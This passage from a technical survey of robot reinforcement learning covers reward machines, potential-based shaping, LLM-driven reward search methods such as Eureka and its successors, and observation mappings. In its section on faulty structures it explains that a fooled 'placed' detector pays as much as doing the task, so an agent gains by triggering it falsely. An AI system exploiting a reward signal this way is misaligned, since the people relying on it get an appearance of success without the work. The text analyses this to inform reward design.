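As in the corridor, the robot gains nothing by going in a loop. Grasping the object and then dropping it reduces the robot's return by 0.9 × 0.171, or about 0.154, the same as waiting for two steps in the grasp stage.

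Toro Icarte and colleagues use the opposite sign. They define the potential as minus the value, which reverses every shaping reward:

| What happens | Total reward, potential = value | Total reward, potential = −value |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping, or bringing the object over the target | 0 | 0 |
| Placing the object | 0 | +2 |
| Waiting in the grasp stage | −0.081 | +0.081 |
| Waiting in the carry stage | −0.09 | +0.09 |
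| Waiting in the place stage | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Dropping the object in the carry stage | −0.171 | +0.171 |

Both versions leave the best policy unchanged, because each adds a fixed constant (−0.81 or +0.81) to every policy's return. Toro Icarte and colleagues argue that the negative sign encourages progress because waiting earns more in later stages. But it also rewards the agent for ending an episode badly. In one of their tasks, an agent has to deliver coffee in an office without stepping on any decorations, and breaking one ends the episode. They point out that the agent receives 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking a decoration, because its potential rises from a negative value to the terminal value of 0. With the positive sign, the agent would lose 0.9 or 1.0 instead. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the positive sign also works in practice and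 makes the shaping rewards easier to interpret.

An engineer can describe the task in linear temporal logic instead of drawing the machine state by state. This formal language is for statements about what must happen over time, such as "eventually grasp the object, after that eventually place it, and never touch the glass". Programs can translate such formulas into finite-state machines and compute the potentials as before. Toro Icarte and colleagues propose reward machines as a common form for several such languages, so that one learning method can work with all of them. However, a machine with finitely many states cannot keep an unbounded count, for example of how many times the robot has visited a place.

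### Evidence from simulated robots

*Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation* (Camacho, Varley and colleagues, 2021) reports the most detailed test on a robot task. It used a simulated UR5 arm with a two-finger gripper over a table measuring one metre by half a metre. The learner was a deep Q-network, which replaces Q-learning's table of values with a neural network. Its input was images from a camera above the table, and each action was a complete pick or place at a chosen pixel.

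Camacho and colleagues built the machine from demonstrations. Hand-coded detectors identified facts such as "red block in hand", and each combination of facts that occurred in a demonstration became a machine state. Edges linked states that directly followed one another in a demonstration. The potential of each state was γᵈ, where d is the number of edges between that state and the goal. For "grasp, carry, place" with a discount of 0.9, the potentials are 0.729, 0.81 and 0.9, which are the earlier values multiplied by 0.9. The goal has a potential of 1 instead of 0, and this potential, left over at the end of the episode, replaces the separate goal reward. Moving one edge closer to the goal again earns exactly 0, and anything else earns less.

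A reward machine provides a learner with a shaped reward and with the machine's state, which indicates the current stage of the task. To separate the effects of the two, Camacho and colleagues trained four learners: one with neither, one with only the shaped reward, one with only the machine state as an extra input, and one with both.

The first task was to stack one red block on another. The plain learner did very badly, and the learner with only the shaped reward did not learn a good policy either. The second learner's Q-values help explain why. When both blocks are on the table, the arm should pick one up. With the discount of 0.7 used here, that action has a true value of 0, and the best placing action has a true value of −0.147. The learner with only the shaped reward gave them nearly equal estimates, −0.073 for picking and −0.090 for placing, and it sometimes chose the wrong kind of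 action. The learner that also received the machine state estimated −0.021 for picking and −0.152 for placing.

The shaped reward was correct, but the network had trouble telling from the image whether there were one or two blocks on the table. Shaping alone was enough when the blocks differed in size, or when the simulator changed the blocks' colour while the gripper was holding one.

In a longer task, the arm had to put three coloured blocks into their designated bins. The learner with both the shaped reward and the machine state needed about 2,000 training steps to reach a good policy. The learner with only the shaped reward needed about 10,000 to reach an acceptable success rate, and the learner with only the machine state never learned a good policy. On this evidence, a reward machine helps most when it changes the observation as well as the reward.

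These experiments suited reward machines unusually well. The detectors worked in a simulator, and the learners had demonstrations as well as their own attempts to learn from. Each pick or place also advanced the machine by one state, so each stage took one action, as value iteration on the machine assumes.

Shaping from reward machines has worked less well when each stage takes many steps. Toro Icarte and colleagues found that it helped ordinary Q-learning in grid worlds but not in continuous environments. In one of these, the agent had to touch moving balls in a given order. When a single policy had to learn ten such tasks, shaping made every method worse.

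One possible reason is that the shaping doesn't reward progress within a stage, such as moving a hand towards an object. With a discount of 0.97, the potentials for the three stages are 0.94, 0.97 and 1. If an arm needs 100 steps to reach and grasp an object, it receives a penalty of about 0.028 on each of the first 99, whatever it does, and almost none on the step when it grasps the object. *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) addresses this by adding numeric features, such as distances, that can shape the reward within a stage.

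A reward machine can also help continuous control without shaping. Because the learning program has access to all the machine's rules, it can compute the reward that any recorded movement would have earned in every other stage. Toro Icarte and colleagues used this additional experience to train a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints to run back and forth between two points. By the end of training, the robot completed an average of nine laps per episode. A learner without the additional experience was no better than random after 30 million steps.

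### Who supplies the structure?

These methods arguably move the engineer's work rather than remove it, because somebody still has to write the machine or the plan and build the event detectors. For "grasp, carry, place", the machine is easy to write, but a physical robot also needs a reliable way to tell whether it is holding the object. Camacho and colleagues suggest detecting events with hand-written rules based on sensor readings, or with neural networks trained to recognize the relevant objects, but both take work for each new kind of event.

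Another option is to learn the machine from experience. Each episode produces a trace, a record of the events that occurred, labelled as successful, failed or incomplete. A program then searches for a small machine that accepts the successful traces, rejects the failed ones and does neither with the incomplete ones. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) alternates this search with training. When the current machine fits the outcomes of recent episodes too poorly, the program searches for a new one, and the policy is retrained from scratch. In the paper's grid-world tasks, agents that learned their machine usually ended up performing about as well as agents given a correct hand-written one, but took longer. This method removes the need to write the machine by hand, but it still requires a list of possible events and a detector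 for each.

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, also do without the detectors. They start from the behaviour of an agent that already does the task well. If the agent acts differently in the same place depending on how it got there, it must be in different stages of the task. For example, an arm above the target might open its hand if it is holding the object and move away if it is not. Each such pair of histories rules out some reward machines. A logic solver then looks for a machine and an assignment of events to states that are consistent with all the pairs.

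Shehab and colleagues prove that histories are sufficient when their length is the number of environment states times the square of the maximum number of machine states. For 100 environment states and four machine states, this is 1,600 steps. The method also requires a model of the environment and an agent that can already do the task, though such an agent is usually what the engineer is trying to produce. Shehab and colleagues demonstrate the method only in grid worlds.

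Language models can write the structure too. In Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues' *SCALAR* (2026), a language model reads the manual of a computer game about gathering materials and making tools, then proposes skills, each with preconditions, effects and reward code. A planner puts the skills in order, and reinforcement learning trains a policy for each one. The model's first proposals can be wrong, for example about how much iron a pickaxe requires, so once some attempts at a skill succeed, the model examines them and corrects the preconditions and effects. The system collected a diamond in 88.2 per cent of attempts, 1.9 times the rate of the best alternative. However, a program can look up whether the player has a pickaxe in the game's inventory, and a robot has no such inventory to read.

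### When the structure is wrong or a detector is fooled

The effect of an error depends on whether the structure supplies only the potential or also the task's own reward. Suppose the gripper closes without grasping anything and sets off the "grasped" detector. The machine moves to the carry stage, but the shaping rewards still telescope, because their sum depends only on which machine states the robot passed through, not on whether the detector was right. The false grasp therefore brings no lasting gain. If each grasp earned a fixed bonus instead, the robot could collect it repeatedly.

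A false "placed" event is more serious. It gives the full reward of 1 and ends the episode, so fooling the detector yields as much reward as doing the task, and more if it is quicker. Shaping cannot correct this, because the mistake is in the reward that shaping is designed to preserve.

Errors in a plan that supplies only the potential can still slow learning considerably. *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping* (Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko, 2016) reports that agents with incorrect plan knowledge take longer to learn the best policy. In some earlier cases, agents would have done better to ignore the plan entirely, even though only part of it was wrong. However, the survey *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) describes plan-based shaping as robust to errors in the plan. Both can be right,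 since some errors cause only a small detour while others lead the agent away from the goal.

Efthymiadis and colleagues propose revising the plan knowledge during learning. *Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity* (2022) instead works with an imprecise, incomplete symbolic model and extracts the subgoals that are still useful. Schubert and colleagues warn that a plan that is wrong as a whole could misdirect learning under their method, which lacks potential-based shaping's guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

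Unreliable detectors are difficult to handle because important events are rare. Parac and colleagues give the example of a coffee sensor that is right 99 per cent of the time, whether or not there is coffee. Only 2 of the 108 cells in their grid contain coffee. When the sensor fires, the probability that the agent has found coffee is just 65 per cent, because the many empty cells produce false alarms.

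Their agent therefore keeps a probability for each machine state instead of assuming that one is correct, and averages their potentials using these probabilities. In "grasp, carry, place", a grasp signal with a 65 per cent chance of being right would give an average potential of 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.81, or about 0.87. The step would then earn −0.028, between the 0 for a grasp detected with certainty and the −0.081 for waiting.

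In Parac and colleagues' experiments, a method that treated the sensor readings as correct did well on the grid tasks with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones. On the hardest of these tasks, visiting four places in order, it never learned a working policy with noisy sensors. Their method solved that task when 90 per cent of detections were right. At 80 per cent, it coped well with sequences of up to three places but was less reliable at four and much worse at five. The chance of recording a successful episode with no sensor errors shrinks exponentially as the task gets longer, so the program has fewer clean examples to learn from.

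Noise can also end episodes too early. The program stops an episode once it estimates at least a 50 per cent probability that the task is over. When several sensors are noisy, this estimate rises a little at every step and can reach the threshold before the agent has delivered anything. In one experiment, a learned machine outperformed the correct hand-written one because its estimate rose more slowly.

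Parac and colleagues do assume that, however noisy the events are, the learner knows for certain whether an episode has ended and whether it succeeded, for example because a person is watching.

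## Searching for reward code with evolution and language models

Reward search doesn't need plans, reward machines or event detectors. Its supporters consider a reward good if policies trained on it score well on the success measure F, even if the reward isn't potential-based and makes little sense to an engineer. This standard accounts for how well a particular algorithm learns from a reward in the time available, which the invariance theorem leaves out. For example, Schubert and colleagues' box-pushing robots learned from a direct reward but not from a potential built from the same score. A search that tried both would have kept the direct reward.

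### Why the best reward can differ from the goal

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave this idea a formal definition. It starts from a particular learning agent, a set of candidate reward functions, a range of environments and a fitness function F, which plays the role of the success measure. An agent that learns from reward r in one of the environments produces a history h, the record of its whole life there. The optimal reward is the one with the highest expected fitness across the environments:

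r* = argmax_r E[F(h)]

The history depends on the agent as well as the reward, so two agents can have different optimal rewards for the same task. Later work calls the search for r* the *optimal reward problem*.

The corridor robot, with its misguided bonus for every step nearer the goal, shows how this can happen. A robot that plans perfectly should not get this bonus, because it would step back and forth forever. But suppose the robot can only compare the rewards for its next step. With the goal reward alone, every action at the start earns 0, so the robot has no basis for choosing among them. With the bonus, it steps nearer each time and reaches the goal. Sorg, Singh and Lewis make the general point in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* that when an agent is limited in its ability to achieve its goals, the designer can benefit from giving it goals that differ from the designer's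 own.

Singh and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent that lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating stopped its hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added one point of fitness. Drinking added nothing. However, the agent could not eat while it was thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 per step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned fixed values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. These were the values of the best one:

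| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

This reward penalizes a hungry agent for being thirsty, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward that beat the best one that ignored thirst had such a penalty. With the penalty, drinking increases the reward immediately. An agent rewarded only for eating could eventually learn to drink, but Q-learning would first have to pass the value of food back, one step at a time, along the whole route from the food to the water.

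Fitness also depended on the size of the penalty, and peaked when the two values in the top row differed by 0.04. A drink lasts about ten steps on average, so this difference makes it worth roughly 0.4, slightly less than the 0.51 the agent gains by eating once. Some other rewards kept the agent free of thirst for much longer but led to low fitness, because they made avoiding thirst too rewarding.

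### Evolving rewards before language models

Singh and colleagues could test every candidate because each consisted of only four numbers. For larger search spaces, researchers turned to evolutionary search, which scores a population of candidates, keeps the best, and alters or combines them to make the next generation. In 2010, Scott Niekum, Andrew Barto and Lee Spector used a form of it called genetic programming, in which the candidates are small programs and the algorithm makes new ones by changing part of a program or swapping parts between two.

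Lewis Chiang, Aleksandra Faust and colleagues applied evolved rewards to robot navigation in 2019. People first chose the terms of the reward, which for a mobile robot might measure its progress towards the goal and its distance from obstacles. An evolutionary search then adjusted the weight of each term.

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) describes this early work as task-specific and limited to the parameters of a given template, although genetic programming can in principle also change a program's structure. Random changes to a program usually break it or make it worse. A language model is much more likely to produce a change that runs and is relevant to the task, so a search can cover a far larger space with a few dozen candidates.

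### Eureka step by step

Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 92 per cent of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, a process that Eureka automates.

It first gives a language model, originally GPT-4, a short description of the task and the parts of the simulator's source code that define the state and action variables. A script extracts these parts and leaves out any existing reward code. The prompt contains general advice on writing rewards, but no examples or hints specific to the task. GPT-4 later receives scores on the success measure, but never the code that computes them.

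GPT-4 then writes 16 reward functions independently. Eureka samples this many because some of them crash. Even if each had a 50% chance of crashing, all 16 would crash only about once in 65,000 rounds. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 ran.

Next, Eureka trains a policy with PPO on each working candidate and scores the policy on F. This step takes by far the most computation. It is practical because the simulator, Isaac Gym, runs on graphics processors and can make training up to a thousand times faster.

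The success score shows which candidate is best but not why. Eureka therefore requires each reward function to return its separate terms along with the total. It records each term's value and the success score at intervals during training, then includes these numbers in the next prompt. If a term never changes, for example, the policy probably hasn't learned to influence it. If one term is a hundred times larger than the rest, it probably dominates the total. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the success scores, results on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by an average of 28.6 per cent.

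Finally, GPT-4 receives the round's best reward function with its statistics and writes 16 revisions. A search tests 80 candidates over five rounds, and Eureka returns the best one.

Ma and colleagues published an example in which a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. The first version of the reward added an orientation term, exp(−20 × error), to the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, which rewarded the hand for keeping its fingers away from the object. Revisions replaced the distance with exp(−10 × distance), which is highest when a finger touches the object, and changed the 20 in the orientation term to 30. They also added a penalty for spinning the object faster than 0.5, but this penalty is largest just above the limit and then shrinks, falling from 0.12 per step at a speed of 0.6 to 0.001 at 1.5. An engineer would probably call that a bug, but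 such a term can survive because the search only checks whether the trained policy scores well.

In 2023, Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine tasks came with Isaac Gym, and the other 20 came from Bi-DexHands, a benchmark in which a pair of five-fingered hands must do things like pass an object or turn a cup. The team compared Eureka's rewards with those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. They reported that Eureka beat the human rewards on 83 per cent of tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52 per cent. The 83 per cent figure seems to include ties, because the detailed results show that Eureka did better or about equally well on 24 of the 29 tasks, which is also 83 per cent.

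The comparison was otherwise fairly strict. Ma and colleagues used PPO settings that had been tuned for the human rewards, and trained five new policies on each final reward. Two rounds of 16 candidates, with revision in between, led to better rewards than 32 first attempts, so the gains didn't come just from trying more candidates. Most of the generated rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, especially on hard tasks. On every task tested, starting the search from a human reward worked better than either using that reward alone or running Eureka from nothing. Ma and colleagues suggest that people know which variables matter but are less good at turning them into a reward.

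Eureka also helped a simulated hand learn to spin a pen, but the hand first had to practise turning the pen to random orientations. A policy trained from scratch on spinning with the same reward could not complete a single cycle.

### Templates and human feedback

Two other systems from 2023 involve people at different stages. In one of them, Language to Rewards, by Wenhao Yu and colleagues, people write the reward functions in advance. One prompt has a language model fill in a template that describes the desired motion, and a second has a language model turn this description into code that sets the functions' parameters. This makes the code less likely to crash, but the reward can only contain what those functions measure.

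Ma and colleagues built these functions from the terms of the human rewards where they could, which gave Language to Rewards an advantage. It did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but much worse on tasks with robot hands. Language to Rewards produced 16 candidates per run and Eureka produced 80, but Eureka was already ahead after its first round, when both had produced 16.

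Text2Reward, by Tianbao Xie and colleagues, has a language model write the whole reward as code, based on a compact description of the environment. People then watch the trained robot and say what should change. This requires people's time, but they can object to behaviour that a success measure doesn't cover. Eureka can use such comments too. Ma and colleagues had a person describe how a simulated humanoid should run, and asked 20 people to compare the result with a policy from the fully automatic search. A large majority preferred the policy developed with human feedback, although it ran a bit slower.

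Before Eureka, Perez, Proux and colleagues (2023) had already used a language model to write reward code from text, in *LARG², Language-based Automatic Reward and Goal Generation*. The rewards were for a robot arm moving objects on a table. If the code crashed, they sent the error message back to the model for correction. They hand-wrote the bonus for lifting an object and the penalty for using many actions, because the model did better when it had less to write. They corrected only faulty code, whereas Eureka also revises code that runs but trains the wrong behavior.

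### Separating the terms from their weights

Eureka rewrites a whole reward function at once, which can make it hard to tell which part is wrong. Suppose a reward for walking has sensible terms but an energy penalty that is 500 times too large. The robot learns to stand still and scores zero, so the search may discard the reward even though changing one number would fix it.

In *ERFSL*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested almost exactly this case. Their system has a language model write one reward term for each user requirement, checks each term separately, and then searches over the weights, five sets at a time. When the energy weight was 500 times too large, the system needed an average of 5.2 rounds, or about 26 sets of weights, to meet all the requirements. A version that rewrote whole reward functions, as Eureka does, made small and rather random changes, and tended to raise the other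 weights instead of lowering the faulty one. The evidence comes from five repetitions of one simulated task, which is not a standard robot benchmark.

R* (Pengyi Li and colleagues, 2025) also handles the structure of a reward separately from its parameters. According to *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), R* makes new structures by exchanging branches between the syntax trees of existing programs, and tunes their parameters from preferences. Tuning from preferences generally means adjusting the parameters until the better of two attempts also earns more reward. This can be done with recorded attempts, without training a new policy for every set of parameters.

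Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, tunes each term of the reward separately using Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the settings tried so far and uses it to choose the next one. This improved scores on the Isaac Gym tasks by 12.4 per cent compared with tuning the reward as a whole. But the terms of a reward often interact, and separate tuning can miss this. For a walking robot, for example, the right reward for speed depends on the penalty for falling.

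### Remembering what worked

Eureka starts each round from the best reward of the previous round, even if an earlier round produced a better one. It still returns the earlier reward at the end if nothing beats it, but it no longer builds on it. Three methods from 2026 address this limitation.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, store all the candidates in a tree, where each child is a revision of its parent. To choose what to revise next, the program starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

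Q + λ(√(2 ln(N_parent + 1) / N_child) + v)

Here Q reflects the best scores in that branch, scaled between 0 and 1, and N is the number of visits. The square root favours branches the search has rarely visited, and its weight λ shrinks as the search goes on.

Suppose the search has visited a parent ten times. One child has a Q of 0.8 and six visits, and the other has a Q of 0.5 and one visit. Ignoring v, a λ of 0.5 gives them values of 1.25 and 1.60, so the search picks the less-visited child despite its lower Q. With a λ of 0.1, the values are 0.89 and 0.72, so the search picks the child with the higher Q.

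The remaining term, v, comes from the language model's estimate of how likely a reward is to produce an expert policy. It is meant for difficult tasks, where the early candidates may all score close to zero. From those scores alone, the search can't identify the most promising candidate, just as a robot with a sparse reward can't identify the most promising of its failed attempts.

After choosing a candidate reward, Gao and colleagues prompt the language model to revise it in one of five ways. The model may change the terms, change the weights, borrow from another high-scoring reward, reason about the series of revisions that led to the candidate, or write something deliberately different from the rewards in other branches.

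*R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of the five best rewards found so far and prompts the language model in three roles. The Explorer proposes unfamiliar terms. The Guardian makes small changes to the best reward, for instance by rescaling a term that outweighs the others. The Evolver combines two good rewards. In the second round the Explorer writes 12 of the 16 candidates, and by the fifth it writes none.

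On a task with a robot hand, the Explorer's rewards scored 4.9 on average, compared with 18.8 for the Guardian and 17.7 for the Evolver. The Explorer is still useful because a search sometimes has nothing worth refining. In one two-handed lifting task, the first round scored zero, and the Explorer then found a reward that worked. When Chang and colleagues kept the shares of the three roles fixed throughout the search, success on a task with a pen fell from 90 to 73 per cent.

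MLREF, by Liu and colleagues, saves individual reward terms instead of whole rewards. It keeps a pool of these terms, called modules, and builds each reward as a weighted sum of some of them. In every round, the language model proposes three revisions of the pool, and can add, delete, modify or rewrite modules in each. The system trains a policy for each revision, then merges the modules from the revisions that scored near or above the best result so far. If none did, it goes back to the previous pool.

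The weights depend partly on the language model's judgement and partly on how closely each module's value followed the success score during training. The second factor can be misleading, because a term that rewards an open cabinet door will rise along with success at opening the door, even if it never helped the robot find the handle. Still, in tests on three tasks, results dropped to 64 per cent of the full system's level when the language model alone set the weights, and to 73 per cent without the pool.

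### Choosing which variables the reward may read

A simulator can have dozens of state variables, and most rewards use only a few. In *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution*, Heng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call the chosen variables and the operations on them the *reward observation space*. Changing this space affects only the reward code, not the observations the policy receives.

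Their method keeps a table showing how often past rewards used each variable and how much success it contributed. The method divides each reward's score equally among its variables, so a reward that uses four variables and reaches 80 per cent success adds 0.2 to each. The language model gets this table in every round, with instructions to favour variables that have contributed a lot or that it has rarely tried. An irrelevant variable gets as much credit as a crucial one if they appear in the same reward, so the table becomes informative only after the model has tried different combinations.

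The search also alternates between two smaller problems. In odd-numbered rounds, the language model chooses different variables. In even-numbered rounds, it keeps the variables and looks for better ways to use them. While the best reward's score is below a threshold, the model chooses different variables in every round and is given only a shortened version of the previous reward, so that it doesn't copy a mediocre design.

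Heng and colleagues gave their method and Eureka the same budget of 80 candidates on the 20 Bi-DexHands tasks. Their method did better on nine, equally well on five and slightly worse on six. They attribute the six losses to thresholds that were too high, which kept the search choosing variables for too long. When they reran two of those six tasks with a lower threshold, their method beat Eureka on both, with success rates of 54 per cent against Eureka's 50 on one and 100 per cent against 96 on the other. They left out the nine Isaac Gym tasks, partly because these have few variables to choose from.

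### What a search costs

Eureka's budget of 80 candidates has become common. Liu and colleagues used 81 for MLREF, in three searches of nine rounds with three candidates each, and 80 for each competing method. Chang and colleagues gave every method 80. Gao and colleagues did the same on the Isaac Gym tasks but raised the limit to 512 on Bi-DexHands. Mo does not state a training budget, so it is unclear how much of that method's lead over Eureka (65.6 versus 55.3 per cent success on Bi-DexHands) comes from better use of the same number of runs.

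Counting only one search also understates the computation Ma and colleagues used. They ran Eureka five times per task, generating 400 candidates for each task, before training the final policies. By comparison, potentials from a reward machine need one training run once someone has written the machine and its detectors.

Researchers usually report Isaac Gym results as a normalized score, where 0 is the result of training on the success measure itself and 1 is the result of training on the human reward. Each row of the next table compares methods that used the same language model and about the same number of candidates. The numbers in parentheses are averages that exclude one task, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet.

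| Comparison | Eureka | RF-Agent | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 (0.83) | 1.70 (1.25) | |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o | 2.00 (1.19) | 2.68 (1.34) | |
| Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.14 (1.64) | 2.63 (1.49) | MLREF: 3.29 (1.56) |
| Chang and colleagues, Qwen3-Max | 1.46 (1.13) | 2.15 (1.26) | R²E: 2.49 (1.36) |

The cabinet task has a large influence on the average normalized scores because the human reward hardly works on it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the human reward scored 0.11 and the success measure alone scored 0.04, so every further gain of 0.07 adds a full point to the normalized score. MLREF scored 0.997 on this task, or almost 14 points when normalized, while no method reached 3 points on any other task in the same comparison. Liu and colleagues report a lead of 25.2 per cent over the next best method. Without the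 cabinet, MLREF would come second to Eureka. R²E would still come first in its comparison, but by a much smaller margin. Solving the cabinet task is an achievement, but these averages are a poor guide to how the methods compare on other tasks.

The language model matters at least as much as the search method. Eureka with GPT-4o had a higher average than RF-Agent with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Excluding the cabinet task, RF-Agent's lead over Eureka fell from 0.42 with GPT-4o-mini to 0.15 with GPT-4o. Elaborate searches may partly make up for weaknesses in the language model, in which case they will be less useful as models improve.

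Results on Bi-DexHands are also inconsistent. Gao and colleagues found that RF-Agent clearly outperformed Eureka with 512 candidates. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, which used about 80 candidates and a different language model, RF-Agent averaged 65.1 per cent success and Eureka 66.4. MLREF had the highest average, at 70.8 per cent, but was best on only two of the ten tasks. Results also varied a lot between training runs. On a kettle task, Eureka's reward led to an average success of 44 per cent, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points.

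Such noise affects the search itself, because the highest of 80 scores may belong to a reward that was merely lucky. Liu and colleagues saw signs of this when they removed parts of MLREF. The weakened versions often selected rewards that did well during the search but worse in the final test, where five new policies trained on each reward for much longer.

Chang and colleagues measured what a larger budget buys. On the pen task, the success of R²E depended on the number of rounds and the number of candidates in each:

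| Rounds × candidates per round | Total candidates | Success on the pen task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 16 | 16 | 39% |
| 5 × 4 | 20 | 60% |
| 5 × 8 | 40 | 75% |
| 3 × 16 | 48 | 65% |
| 5 × 16 | 80 | 90% |
| 7 × 16 | 112 | 92% |
| 5 × 24 | 120 | 95% |

With a small budget, adding rounds worked better than adding candidates per round. Forty candidates over five rounds did better than 48 over three, because later candidates could build on more feedback. Beyond 80 candidates, each additional training run helped much less.

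A search can also save computing power by not training every candidate to the end. ORSO (Online Reward Selection and Policy Optimization) divides training time among a set of candidate rewards. It keeps a separate policy for each reward, trains one of them for a short time, and uses the success scores so far to decide which to train next. For example, if a search trained 80 policies for a tenth of the usual time and then finished only the best eight, it would use as much computation as about 15 full training runs instead of 80. Such a search could drop a reward whose policy starts slowly but would have ended up the best, so a method like ORSO has to keep giving some training to candidates that are currently behind.

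## Observation mappings: choosing and transforming what the robot perceives

Eureka and its successors change the reward but not the policy's inputs. This cannot work if the inputs omit information the robot needs. Suppose an arm has to sort red and blue blocks into two bins, and its observation contains each block's position but not its colour. A red block and a blue block in the same spot produce the same input, so the policy treats them alike whatever the reward is.

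More often, the observation contains the information, but in a form that is hard for the network to use. For example, Camacho and colleagues' block-stacking learner had difficulty distinguishing one block from two. The observation mapping φ affects both problems because it determines what information the policy receives and how much processing the network must learn.

### From simulator state to policy input

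Park and colleagues published the observation code for Anymal, a simulated four-legged robot that has to walk at a commanded speed. The code uses several of the usual operations.

The simplest operation is selecting variables. In shortened form, the last line of the code is

`obs = concat(v_body, w_body, gravity_body, command, q, dq, last_action)`

The observations are the body's linear and angular velocity, the direction of gravity, the commanded speeds, the joint positions and velocities, and the previous action. They exclude the robot's position in the simulated world and its compass heading, since neither affects how it should move its legs.

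Another operation expresses quantities in the robot's own frame:

`v_body = quat_rotate_inverse(base_quat, v_world)`

Here `base_quat` holds four numbers that describe the body's orientation. A robot walking forward at one metre per second has velocity (0, 1, 0) in world coordinates if it faces north and (1, 0, 0) if it faces east. In the robot's own frame, the velocity is (1, 0, 0) either way, so the network does not have to learn to walk separately in every direction. The direction of gravity in the robot's frame is also the same whichever way the robot faces. It is (0, 0, −1) when the robot is level and about (0.5, 0, −0.87) when it tips forward by 30 degrees.

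The code also multiplies variables by constants, as in `dq = dof_vel_scale * dof_vel`. Joint angles are usually around 1 radian, but a joint can turn at 20 radians per second. Without scaling, these large velocities would dominate the network's output early in training. A factor of 0.05 would reduce a velocity of 20 to 1, which is about the size of the angles.

A robot arm typically also needs offsets between objects:

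`offset = target_pos - hand_pos`

If the hand is at 0.42 metres and the target is at 0.50 metres, the offset is 0.08 metres, and it stays the same if both move the same distance in the same direction across the table.

For repetitive movements such as walking, an engineer can add the phase, which runs from 0 to 1 over each cycle of steps. A phase of 0.99 and a phase of 0.01 are almost the same moment, but the numbers are far apart. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, therefore gave their walking policies the pair

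(sin 2πp, cos 2πp)

which is (−0.06, 1.00) at p = 0.99 and (0.06, 1.00) at p = 0.01. Without this input, their robot failed to learn a cyclic gait. In tasks with distinct stages, the state of a reward machine serves the same purpose.

History lets a policy infer things that a single moment doesn't show:

`obs = concat(o[t], o[t-1], a[t-1])`

For example, if an object was at 0.30 metres 0.02 seconds ago and is now at 0.31 metres, it is moving at 0.5 metres per second. Anymal's previous action is a minimal form of history.

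Finally, a mapping can include a prediction, such as where a moving target will be in a fifth of a second:

`future_offset = target_pos + 0.2 * target_vel - hand_pos`

For a target moving at five centimetres per second, the arm would aim one centimetre ahead, which helps if its joints take time to respond.

### When an observation is enough

A policy that receives only φ(s) has to behave the same way in all states with the same observation. It can still be optimal if, for every observation, some action is optimal in all the states that produce it. If two states share an observation but have no optimal action in common, they are *aliased*, and the policy cannot act optimally in both.

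For example, suppose a gripper slides along a rail with ten positions, numbered 0 to 9 from left to right, and has to reach a target at one of them. There are 100 combinations of gripper and target position but only 19 possible offsets (target position minus gripper position). The offset is enough to act perfectly, because the gripper should slide right if the offset is positive and left if it is negative.

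Now a low barrier stands between positions 4 and 5, so the gripper has to lift, slide over it and lower itself at the target. The policy observes the offset and whether the gripper is raised. The discount factor is 0.9, and reaching the target earns a reward of 1.

| Start and target | Offset | Best actions | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | +2 | slide, slide | 0.90 |
| 4 to 6 | +2 | lift, slide, slide, lower | 0.73 |

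Both rows begin with the same observation but require different first actions. A policy that slides at an offset of +2 gets stuck at the barrier in the second case and earns 0. A policy that lifts at that offset earns 0.73 in both cases but wastes two steps in the first. Reward shaping can change which of these behaviors the policy learns, but it cannot make the policy choose the best first action in both cases.

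Adding the gripper's position on the rail solves the problem as long as the barrier never moves. If the barrier moves between episodes, the policy also needs the offset to the barrier. Adding history also helps, because if the last action was to slide and the offset did not change, the gripper must be blocked and should lift. The robot then wastes one step at the barrier, for a return of 0.66, and no steps where the rail is clear.

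### Treating several states as one

Grouping states in this way is called *state abstraction*. Some standards for it are stricter than preserving the best action, and the best known of these is *bisimulation*. Two states are bisimilar if each action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads to each group of bisimilar states with the same probability. A learner can then treat each group as a single state without losing any information about the task's rewards.

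Even on the empty rail, the offset does not quite meet this standard. The offset is 2 both when the gripper is at 4 and the target at 6, and when the gripper is at 0 and the target at 2. Sliding left increases the offset to 3 in the first state but does nothing in the second, because the rail ends at 0. The two states are therefore not bisimilar, although sliding right is best in both.

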